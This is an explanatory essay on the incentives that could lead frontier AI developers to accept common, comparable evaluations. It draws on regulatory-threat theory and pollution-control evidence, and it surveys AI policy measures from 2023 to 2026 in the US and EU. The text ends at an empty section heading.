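# Why AI developers might accept common evaluations: regulation, liability, reputation and secrecy

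## What a common evaluation is and what accepting one involves

A common evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) is a test in which models from several companies go through the same written procedure, so that outsiders can compare the results. The most relevant companies are the frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They test their own models before release and often let outsiders test them too, but seldom under the same rules as their rivals.

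The law seldom requires developers to accept common evaluations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how legislators in California and New York wrote a requirement for outside evaluation into their bills and later removed it. Under the final versions, developers only have to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement in the bill it approved in 2026, but requiring a developer to bring in an outside evaluator does not require it to take the same test as a competitor. For now, common evaluations depend largely on whether developers want them.

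### Evaluation, protocol and audit

Suppose that a company called Alder wants to know how much help its model, Heron, could give to someone planning a cyberattack. Alder's engineers build forty simulated computer networks, hide a file in each, and count how many of the files Heron can steal. This test is an evaluation, a term that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses broadly for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models and systems or of the organisations that run them.

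Heron steals 12 files out of 40, but that figure means little without the evaluation protocol, the written rules of the test. A protocol fixes the tasks (which networks, and whether they could have appeared in Heron's training data), the access and tools (whether the safety filters are on, how many attempts the model gets), the scoring (whether breaking in without finding the file counts) and the reporting. Changing any of these can affect results more than the differences between models do. If Heron has a 30 per cent chance of success on each network in a single attempt, ten independent attempts raise that chance to 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent. A rival that steals 28 files with ten attempts at each network may therefore be a much weaker attacker than Heron. A common evaluation tests both models under the same protocol so that their results can be compared.

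An audit, by contrast, starts from what the company has promised. Suppose Alder has told the public that it filters out requests for help with cyberattacks and will hold back any model that steals more than half the files. An auditor would read the test logs, interview staff, try the filter and find out whether anyone overruled the limit. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, which then gives assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. The auditor may rerun the forty-network test, so an audit can include an evaluation. But Alder could pass this audit even if Heron turned out to be the most dangerous of five models in a common evaluation, because the audit checks whether Alder kept its promises.

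### Four degrees of acceptance

"Accepting" a common evaluation can be divided into four degrees, based on what the developer gives up. A company that welcomes one degree may refuse the next.

| Degree | What the developer hands over | What it still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Giving access | Use of the model, perhaps before release; staff time to set it up and answer questions | The terms of the test, publication, release |
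| Following a shared protocol | The choice of tasks, tools and scoring; more staff time to fit the model to the rules | Publication, release |
| Publishing comparable results | The decision on which results appear, when, and beside whose | Release |
| Being bound by the results | The freedom to release a model that misses an agreed limit | Whatever the rules leave open |

Testers can have different levels of access to a model. Brundage and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which testers send requests and read the answers, from grey-box access, which adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning. White-box access lets testers examine the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A further kind of access covers training data, source code, internal logs, or a version of the model trained without the usual refusals. That version matters a good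 deal for the cyberattack test, because testers learn little about whether a model could attack a network if it refuses to try.

The staff time an evaluation takes is easy to underestimate. Outside testers run into low request limits, faults that appear only after hours of running, and models that the developer updates halfway through the test. Only the developer's own engineers can fix most of these problems.

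The fourth degree is the rarest. Alder would reach it by agreeing, before anyone ran the test, to keep Heron off the market if it stole more than twenty files. By comparison, the US executive order of June 2026 only invites developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

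### Where present practice falls

A public leaderboard, which ranks models by their scores on a fixed set of tasks, often doesn't need developers' acceptance. Anyone who can buy access to a model can test it and publish the score, whether or not the developer approves. Without the developer's cooperation, however, testers see only the product on sale, with its safeguards on, whereas the riskiest systems may be in use only inside the company or with selected customers.

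Confidential testing by a government body, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can go deeper and take place before release. This testing normally reaches only the first degree. An agency might run identical tasks on every model it receives, which would amount to the second degree, but buyers and rivals could not tell, because governments publish little about individual tests.

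The largest American developers have most recently promised outside audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord with the White House under which six companies agreed in September 2026 to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their internal controls work. They have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In terms of the four degrees, the companies have promised access. An auditor may see more of a company than any leaderboard or agency does, but examining each company's own controls yields six separate verdicts, with no shared scale for comparing them.

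Two rivals can also test each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Each gave the other access to its models, ran its own tests on the other's models and published the results. They did this without a jointly agreed protocol, so the degrees need not come in order.

Most practice is at the first degree. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and that those who saw non-public information almost always worked under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Testing rarely lasted more than a few weeks and often lasted only days. Because evaluators used different tasks and scoring rules, comparing their results was "difficult or meaningless". OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside testers, Google DeepMind disclosed less about its own, and Meta, Mistral and xAI varied more in how much they engaged with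 them. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

Openness about results also does not make up for the missing protocol, because the disclosures still describe how a model did on the company's own test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' written safety policies, gave Anthropic's policy 90 per cent for sharing results with the public, government and its own board. The policy scored only 50 per cent on replication because it did not require third parties to reproduce the results.

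Some developers are at least discussing a move to the second degree. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the self-regulator that oversees American brokers (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body could write a shared protocol, or it could confine itself to general good practice, which would leave results as hard to compare as before.

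### Fuller acceptance in climate science

The second and third degrees are routine in climate science. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), now in its seventh phase, coordinates experiments on the large computer models that simulate the Earth's climate. *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's core set of eight baseline experiments as mandatory. In one, each modelling centre quadruples the carbon dioxide in its simulated atmosphere all at once. In another, the carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year, and a third recreates the climate of the recent past.

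CMIP's rules give a centre little room to make its model look better than it is. Under the project's guidance for modellers, centres should use standard input data and record any departure from them. A centre must document its model and then register before it can publish output in the project's archive. Its first priority is then to supply more than 130 listed variables from every experiment, in a uniform file format. If someone finds an error, the centre documents it publicly, withdraws the faulty data and issues a corrected version. The project's results have been central to every report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change since the project began.

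Two features of CMIP limit the parallel with AI. Climate centres run the experiments themselves instead of handing their models to an outside tester, and they release the output, which other scientists can examine in detail. Also, no score stops a centre from using its model, so CMIP never reaches the fourth degree.

A larger difference is that the centres are mostly publicly funded. Germany's contribution, for instance, is coordinated by the national weather service, according to the German climate computing centre (DKRZ, 2025). A centre whose model compares badly may be somewhat embarrassed, but it has no customers to lose. Dunne and colleagues still acknowledge that the burden falls mostly on the modelling centres while the credit goes to the scientists who analyse the data, and they designed the seventh phase partly to lighten that burden. If public institutes with a scientific mission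 find the burden hard to justify, a commercial developer will need a clearer benefit.

### The participation condition

That return can be written as a simple condition. A developer accepts a common evaluation when

*expected gains from milder law + government goodwill + lower liability + more sales + better standing in policy debates > direct cost + proprietary cost.*

The direct cost consists of staff time, computing and fees. The proprietary cost is the loss a company suffers when its disclosures help rivals, attackers or opponents. "Expected" means the developer weighs each outcome by its probability. The developer compares every term with what would happen if it declined, and declining may itself harm the developer once rivals have joined.

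A company's decision can depend on the degree of acceptance required, as some invented figures illustrate. Alder sees a 40 per cent chance that a published comparison will favour Heron and bring in $50 million of sales, and a 60 per cent chance that it will go badly and lose $30 million. The expected gain is $20 million less $18 million, or $2 million. Taking part also earns government goodwill worth $2 million. Alder expects a direct cost of $1 million and a proprietary cost of $5 million, so it refuses because the total cost of $6 million exceeds the total benefit of $4 million. If the results stay confidential, they no longer affect sales, but the proprietary cost drops to $0.5 million. Alder then accepts, because the goodwill alone outweighs the total cost of $1.5 million. A company in this position would be consistent in opening its model to a government tester while resisting a published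 ranking, which fits present practice.

Any of the terms can turn negative. A test that uncovers an alarming ability may lead to stricter law, and a good relationship with government testers may not soften the response. Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI when it released its Mythos model on a restricted basis in April 2026. According to CSIS, the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself led the White House to explore government review before release. The June order that followed was voluntary, but in the same month the government barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. No common evaluation set off these events, but one could easily produce similar findings.

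The other gains also carry risks. A test report can help a company show a court that it took care, but it can also help an injured person show that the company knew of the danger. A ranking may raise one developer's sales and lower another's. On reputation, Brundage and colleagues warn that candid reports of safety incidents can provoke a media backlash, which gives developers a reason to obscure them.

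Accepting a common evaluation can also benefit a developer. Tests by CAISI and UK AISI have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release, and a single shared test might replace several separate ones for different customers. Disclosing a strong result can help a company commercially if it discourages a competitor or attracts researchers.

The reasons companies give for taking part are therefore weak evidence of their motives. A developer that hopes to keep legislators away can make a statement about safety just as easily as one that means it. The White House accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will one day become law, while President Trump, who has resisted new AI rules, told reporters that companies should police themselves. A company might have signed out of real concern about safety, to please the White House, or in the hope that voluntary promises will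 be enough. Better evidence comes from situations in which these motives would lead to different actions, such as whether a developer keeps publishing after a poor result, keeps its testers when legislation becomes less likely, or submits to a protocol that a rival would have chosen.

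## The threat of regulation as a reason to act first

The regulatory shadow is the effect that a possible future law has on what companies do now. It is the source of the first gain in the participation condition, milder law. Most of the theory about this effect and nearly all of the measurements of it come from pollution control. American factories have reported their toxic releases to a public database since the late 1980s, so researchers can check whether companies that volunteered did what they promised.

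### Stopping a law, shaping it or preparing for it

Suppose legislators are debating a bill that would require outside testing of frontier models. Alder, the invented developer of Heron, might accept a common evaluation to make the bill less likely to pass, or less strict if it does. Alder would then need to act before the vote and make sure legislators knew about it. Once the bill had failed, Alder would have little reason to continue with the evaluation.

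Alder might instead expect some law to pass and want a say in its content. It would then work on the protocol, hoping that legislators copy a test that Heron handles well, and it might even support the bill. A strict rule can benefit a firm if compliance costs its rivals more. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, include this motive as one explanation for why firms cut pollution more than the law requires.

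If the law looks certain to pass, Alder may take the test early so that the result counts as compliance later. The law might contain a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some liability or duty if it meets stated conditions. In that case, Alder would care most about whether the final version recognises the protocol Alder has already followed.

While a bill is pending, an outsider can hardly tell these aims apart. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014), which concerns schemes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), mentions forestalling and influencing future rules together, as part of a "more cynical view" of why firms volunteer. The aims become easier to distinguish once the bill passes or fails. A company that only wanted to forestall it can drop the test either way, whereas one that was preparing for the law has most reason to continue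 if the bill passes.

### Bargaining with a regulator

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator negotiating with a single polluter, an approach they developed further in a better-known article of 1998. The two sides first try to agree on how much pollution the firm will cut. If they succeed, the firm makes the cut and no law follows. If they fail, the legislature may impose a cut of its own, and both sides have an idea of how likely that is. The firm will accept any agreement that meets this condition:

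*cost of the agreement ≤ probability of the law × cost of obeying the law.*

Invented numbers can illustrate this for AI testing. A proposed law would make Alder pay for 100 days of outside testing a year at $1 million a day, and it has a 50 per cent chance of passing. Without an agreement, Alder therefore expects to pay $50 million. Voluntary testing costs $0.8 million a day because Alder can arrange it more flexibly, so Alder would agree to up to 62.5 days. A regulator who cares only about the amount of testing would get 50 days on average if the talks failed. Both sides therefore gain from any figure between 50 and 62.5 days, and their bargaining power determines where in that range they settle.

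If the probability of the law rises to 80 per cent, the range moves up to between 80 and 100 days. Segerson and Miceli also find, in general terms, that a more likely law will usually produce a more demanding agreement. They find that with one firm, some agreement always benefits both sides. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can reach the level that is best for society, but this is not guaranteed. With several firms, each may hope that the others will do the work, and they may never reach an agreement.

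Whether the public gains depends on what would have happened otherwise. In the first version of the example, the public gets at least 50 days of testing for certain instead of an even chance of 100 days or none. But if the legislature already had the votes, the regulator has given up between a third and a half of the testing that the law would have required.

### Moving before anyone asks

Firms can also act without a regulator's involvement. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that move first by choosing how far to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether to organise and press for a law, which takes time and money. The political process produces a law only if they organise. The paper compares the citizens to a new competitor deciding whether to enter a market. An established firm usually keeps competitors out by making entry less attractive,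 but here the firms keep citizens out of politics by giving them part of what they want.

Suppose a campaign for AI testing would cost a citizens' group 10 and would certainly win a law worth 25 to its members. The group expects a net gain of 15, so it campaigns. Now suppose the developers voluntarily adopt tests worth 16 to the members. A law would add only 9 to that, less than the cost of the campaign, so the group does not campaign. The developers have no reason to offer 20, because anything over 15 is enough to prevent the campaign. If the campaign cost only 5, they would have to offer more than 20. If it cost 25 or more, they would not need to offer anything.

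On these assumptions, the citizens end up slightly better off than if they had campaigned, the developers avoid a costlier law, and neither side spends money on lobbying. But this result depends on the citizens knowing what the tests are worth. If they believe the value is 16 when it is really 6, they have passed up a net gain of 15 for much less. They also lose if the developers drop the tests after the group has disbanded, since organising again costs another 10. People outside the group, whose interests its members never weighed, may have wanted the law for different reasons.

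Publishing test results is a form of disclosure. In *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) modelled firms that disclose more in order to avoid a disclosure law. The firms mostly reveal just enough to deter it. In many cases deterrence works only if some firms reveal more than others, which gives them a reason to argue over who should reveal more. Suijs and Wielhouwer illustrate the reasoning with a 2007 speech to an accountants' conference, in which Harvey Pitt, a former head of the US securities regulator, urged hedge funds to regulate themselves, since "for a few dollars more the industry can protect itself" from government intervention.

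### Five developers and one test

The same reasoning can be applied to a common evaluation. Five developers, including Alder, face a bill that would cost each of them 100, and its chance of passing is 0.5. If all five accept the evaluation, the chance falls to 0.3. Each developer's expected cost from the law drops from 50 to 30, a saving of 20. Accepting costs 15, so each comes out 5 ahead. In general, acceptance pays when

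*fall in the probability of the law × cost of the law > cost of accepting.*

With these costs, the evaluation has to lower the probability by more than 15 percentage points. The gain therefore disappears if the law is very unlikely or if nothing can stop it:

| Situation | Probability of the law without and with the test | Saving per developer | Cost of accepting | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
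| The outcome is open | 0.5 and 0.3 | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| The threat is not credible | 0.05 and 0.03 | 2 | 15 | −13 |
| The law is certain | 1 and 1 | 0 | 15 | −15 |
| The law is certain but gives credit for the test, cutting its cost to 80 | 1 and 1 | 20 | 15 | +5 |

If the threat of regulation is not credible, even defeating the bill would save each developer only 5. If the law is certain to pass, developers can't prevent it by acting first, but they may still accept the test if they can shape the law or have their early work count toward compliance. A legislature that has already decided to regulate therefore needs to offer credit for voluntary testing if it wants developers to do it.

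The developers will also look for the cheapest step that makes regulation less likely. Suppose that giving testers access to the models, the first of the four degrees of acceptance, costs each developer 4 and lowers the probability of regulation to 0.4. That saves each developer 10, for a net gain of 6. Completing the evaluation and publishing the results would gain each only 5, so all five would stop at access. Legislators could prevent this by giving no credit for access alone. If the probability stayed at 0.5 until comparable results appeared, access would cost 4 and save nothing, and publication would become the better choice.

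All of this assumes that the five firms act together. But each would do even better if the other four lowered the probability without it, and this problem grows with the number of firms. Frontier AI has few developers, which should make coordination easier.

### What makes a threat believable

Legislators often threaten more than they pass, so companies have to judge which threats to take seriously. *Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) examines ten cases from different areas of American policy. Some threats were explicit and others implicit, and in some cases firms acted before a threat was made. Halfteck discusses how a legislator's prior commitments, reputation and emotions can make a threat credible. A committee chair who has publicly promised to bring a bill by a certain date would lose face by dropping it. A legislature that carried out its last threat needs to say less to be believed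 the next time. After a serious accident, angry legislators may pass a law even when a calm calculation would favour a deal.

Political scientists describe similar situations as self-regulation in the "shadow of hierarchy", meaning the state's power to impose rules if the industry does not act. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert used the idea in a 2008 study of voluntary environmental commitments by the European paper and plastics industries, and found that the prospect of legislation was an important incentive. Such threats are probably easier to make where the executive has firm control over lawmaking. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) observe that policymaking in Japan and European countries lets agencies use the threat of stricter rules to get firms to join voluntary programmes.

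Halfteck does not recommend legislative threats, although he thinks they can control behaviour better than rules written from above. A legislator who gets results by threat needs no majority, faces no presidential veto and leaves nothing for a court to review. Halfteck argues that in the long run the damage to democratic and constitutional principles outweighs the gains. He prefers legislation that sets outcomes, takes effect only after a delay and lapses under stated conditions. Such a law would also address the credibility problem, because legislators would already have voted and companies would know what they had to do to avoid its effects.

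### Evidence from toxic chemicals

The most closely studied voluntary scheme is the EPA's 33/50 programme, which began in 1991. The agency asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It could not enforce these targets, but a firm that joined had to file a plan for reaching them. By 1995 the agency had invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 had accepted. Those that accepted included many of the largest polluters and accounted for 58.8 per cent of the releases in 1990.

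Researchers have disagreed about how much the programme reduced chemical releases. Between 1990 and 1996, participants cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59.3 per cent and non-participants by 42.9 per cent, while releases of other reported chemicals fell by 25.3 per cent. But the firms that joined may have been planning larger cuts anyway.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry and accounted for firms choosing whether to join. They concluded that participation significantly reduced releases between 1991 and 1993, by less than 19 per cent according to Innes and Sam. The firms' motives included gaining public recognition and avoiding the costs of liability and of complying with mandatory rules. Participation lowered their current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits, which is consistent with firms paying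 early to avoid a larger cost later.

Innes and Sam found a much larger effect. They followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995 and estimated that participation cut participants' releases by more than 45 per cent of their 1990 level, mostly in the first year. They also cite earlier work by Vidovic and Khanna in which the effect disappears after allowing for changes over time. In *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Bi and Khanna (2012) used data on individual plants instead of whole firms. They again found faster reductions among participants, but the effect was weaker in firm-level data. On balance, this work suggests that the programme had some effect, but its size is uncertain.

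The firms' reasons for joining matter more to the forestalling argument. Innes and Sam's clearest finding concerns enforcement of existing laws. A firm that had recently faced an enforcement action was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. By 1995, participation had reduced inspections by 26 to 37 per cent, depending on the statistical method, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44 per cent. Firms seem to have expected this gentler treatment even though the EPA had officially described participation as "enforcement neutral".

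The evidence that firms also wanted to prevent new laws is weaker. Innes and Sam could not observe the threat of legislation directly, so they used the number of Sierra Club members per person in the states where a firm had plants, assuming that a large environmental movement makes new law more likely. After adjusting for other differences between firms, they found that firms in states with more members were more likely to join and had lower releases. The relationship with joining is of modest statistical strength, and it does not appear without the adjustment, since participants on average came from states with slightly fewer members than non-participants did. Maxwell and colleagues used a similar measure, membership of conservation groups, and found that firms cut toxic releases more where membership was higher. Both results are consistent with firms trying to forestall legislation, but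 also with local pressure on plant managers or a fear of protests.

A study of metal-finishing plants addresses the question more directly because it examines a specific proposed rule. In 1995 the EPA proposed stricter limits on the industry's waste water. Two years later, with that proposal still pending, it launched a voluntary programme for the same industry. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, compared 65 plants that joined with 134 that did not. They measured each plant's exposure to the threat of regulation by the share of its air emissions that came from chemicals covered by the proposed rule.

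Over the whole period, the voluntary programme produced little or no extra reduction in emissions, although participants did better than non-participants in its later years. The threat of the rule was associated with significant reductions in both groups. Between 1995 and 2003, average emissions fell by 56 per cent at non-participating plants and by 7 per cent at participating plants, which had started from a much lower level. Because a threat to regulate a whole industry can also change the conduct of firms that never join a voluntary programme, comparing participants with non-participants may understate the threat's effect.

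The metal finishers also escaped the rule. When the EPA left them out of the final version in 2003, its stated reason was an analysis showing that the rule would have closed half of the industry's job shops, the plants that finish metal for other firms. Two years earlier, when it proposed a stricter version, the agency had argued against leaving the industry out. Plants had reduced their emissions under the threat of regulation, but the EPA did not cite those reductions to justify the exemption, so the case does not clearly show that acting first forestalled the rule.

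Firms may not keep the promises they make under threat. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Among facilities that had committed to police themselves, those that regulators kept under heavy surveillance, along with their competitors, were more likely to improve their compliance. Facilities were less likely to improve if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions, or if they had a poor record to begin with.

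These findings concern sanctions against particular facilities under existing law, so they do not show that the threat of new law is useless. But they suggest that a threat can get a firm to sign an agreement without getting it to do what it agreed to. How well a common evaluation worked would depend heavily on whether someone outside the company could check that it had supplied the right model and followed the protocol.

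### Whether the same argument works for AI testing

The threat has to be credible to the people who decide whether a developer takes part. A developer that sells its models worldwide faces several legislatures, and a voluntary test that satisfies one may not stop another from regulating. Legislators also cannot promise that their successors will not regulate the industry. In the five-developer example, a 0.3 chance of the law remains after everyone has accepted the test. A developer that thinks the remaining chance is really 0.4 will stay out, because accepting would save it only 10 and cost it 15.

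Legislators also have to see a voluntary step for it to forestall a law. Participation in 33/50 was not very visible, and Innes and Sam report that even researchers needed some effort to obtain the names of participants. But anyone could look up the releases in the public database. AI developers have no such common record, and most legislators can't see the results of a confidential test by a government agency. A developer that wants to forestall a law therefore has a reason to publish comparable results, despite its interest in keeping them private.

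Even a visible test helps prevent regulation only if legislators regard it as a substitute for the law they had in mind. A good score on the cyberattack test would do little to persuade a legislator whose bill is about children's use of chatbots. Legislators may also want powers that no voluntary test provides, such as the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. A company can withdraw from a voluntary evaluation after one bad year, and legislators who expect that will not give up much in return for the company's participation.

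The parallel with pollution is weakest here because a factory that cuts its releases reduces the harm that worried legislators, whereas an evaluation only measures a model, and the results may be alarming. Suppose the common test has a one in four chance of finding something bad enough to raise the probability of the law to 0.9, and that otherwise the probability falls to 0.3 as before. The average is then 0.45, barely below the initial 0.5. Each developer saves 5 on average but pays 15, and so ends up 10 worse off. Developers with no other motive would rather run the test in private first and publish only if the results were reassuring. To prevent that, legislators would have to make developers commit to publishing the results before anyone knew what they were.

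## How AI developers have responded to the prospect of law

A developer that acts ahead of a law may want to stop it, shape it or earn credit for complying early. Different companies have had each of these aims at different times. Between 2023 and 2026, the frontier developers made promises to two American presidents, and most of them signed a European code. OpenAI, which had opposed regulation in California, later asked Congress for mandatory rules.

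### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more had joined by the following summer. The commitments included having both staff and outsiders test models for dangerous behaviour before release, and protecting model weights from theft. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

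Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They wrote a scoring rubric for each commitment and gave points for conduct that a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero.

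A company that scored zero may still have guarded its model weights, because the method counts only public evidence and companies have good reasons to keep security measures private. But legislators considering whether promises can replace a law mostly see the same public evidence.

### OpenAI's letter to California

In August 2025 California's legislature was considering SB 53, a bill to make large frontier developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a stronger bill the year before that would have required safety testing of some models before release. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed that bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

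OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). In it, OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency, such as CAISI.

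OpenAI was requesting a safe harbour that was easy to qualify for, since a developer only had to sign, whatever the tests later found. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code, and it had already committed to CAISI evaluations of capabilities relevant to national security. If Newsom had agreed, OpenAI would have complied with California's law without doing anything new.

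The proposal would still have given other developers a reason to let CAISI test their models, since an agreement would have brought them less strict legal requirements as well as goodwill in Washington. But it would have given them no reason to do more than provide access.

Lehane's best argument was that federal testers can draw on sensitive information and national security expertise that a state lacks. SB 53, however, didn't require California to test models. It covered published safety policies, incident reports and whistleblower protection, none of which a CAISI agreement provides. The European code comes closer, because its signatories write safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they report to EU authorities rather than to California.

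In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) also warned that the roughly 1,000 bills then before state legislatures could create a patchwork of rules that would slow innovation without improving safety. It argued that Chinese companies would probably ignore such rules and benefit from the burden on American companies.

Newsom signed SB 53 the following month. The law meets a small part of the request by allowing California's emergency services office to let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule. OpenAI supported the bill only after Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The letter and the late support suggest that OpenAI expected some law to pass and wanted its existing arrangements to count.

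### A voluntary code under a binding law

The European code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document them, and companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. A company that doesn't sign the code has to show the Commission in some other way that it meets these duties.

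OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Because the Act was already law, the signatories can't have been trying to prevent it. Their incentive was the credit it gave for voluntary steps, and Meta's refusal shows that developers didn't all value that credit equally.

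Under the code, signatories whose models pose the greatest risks should bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. But companies still have considerable choice over the tests, so two of them could follow the code and publish results that can't be compared.

For the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to withdraw one from the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alder, with an invented turnover of €20 billion, could be fined up to €600 million. Signing the code is worth €60 million to Alder if following it removes a 10 per cent chance of the full fine, and €6 million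 if it removes a 1 per cent chance.

Companies therefore have to judge how strictly the Commission will enforce the Act. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that Brussels had agreed to cut back the Act and that a team of 36 people was responsible for enforcing it (*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). A company that signed only because it feared a fine now has less reason to do more than the minimum.

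### The American bills of 2026

In the United States, the threat of law became much more specific in the summer of 2026. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also provided for independent verification organisations to assess developers.

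In return, for three years states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. This displacement of state law by federal law is called federal preemption. Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call found that the bill did not distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn the minimum standard now set by state law into a federal maximum.

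Seven weeks later the same two sponsors introduced a revised version of the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act. Its duties rise with the size of the developer, as set out in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it deploys it, and report critical safety incidents.
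- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit.
- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer would have to retain a licensed verification organisation with access to its records at any time.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that the top tier would cover roughly five companies. A verification organisation that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, and could renew the suspension only on a fresh finding. Outside findings could therefore keep a model off the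 market, as in the fourth degree of acceptance.

The sponsors also narrowed the preemption clause. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting, but states would keep their laws on children, the use of AI and government purchasing. Several critics of the June draft praised the new bill. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions released by Lori Trahan's office, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called it the strongest federal proposal to date, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

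The bill then stalled in the House. On 16 September, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act on AI immediately (Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

States moved faster, and in July Illinois enacted annual independent audits for major frontier developers. On 9 September Newsom signed two California bills on who may carry out such audits. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, from which date only registered auditors may conduct the audits the law covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). The Business Software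 Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

| Measure | Legal force | Outside check on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Independent evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Law since 2025 | Developers disclose whether they use outside evaluators |
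| Illinois's safety act | Law since July 2026 | Annual independent audit |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | Rules on who may assess or audit |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |

These measures would create a supply of qualified auditors, and some would require developers to hire them, but a regulator or the auditors would still have to choose one protocol.

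### OpenAI's change of position

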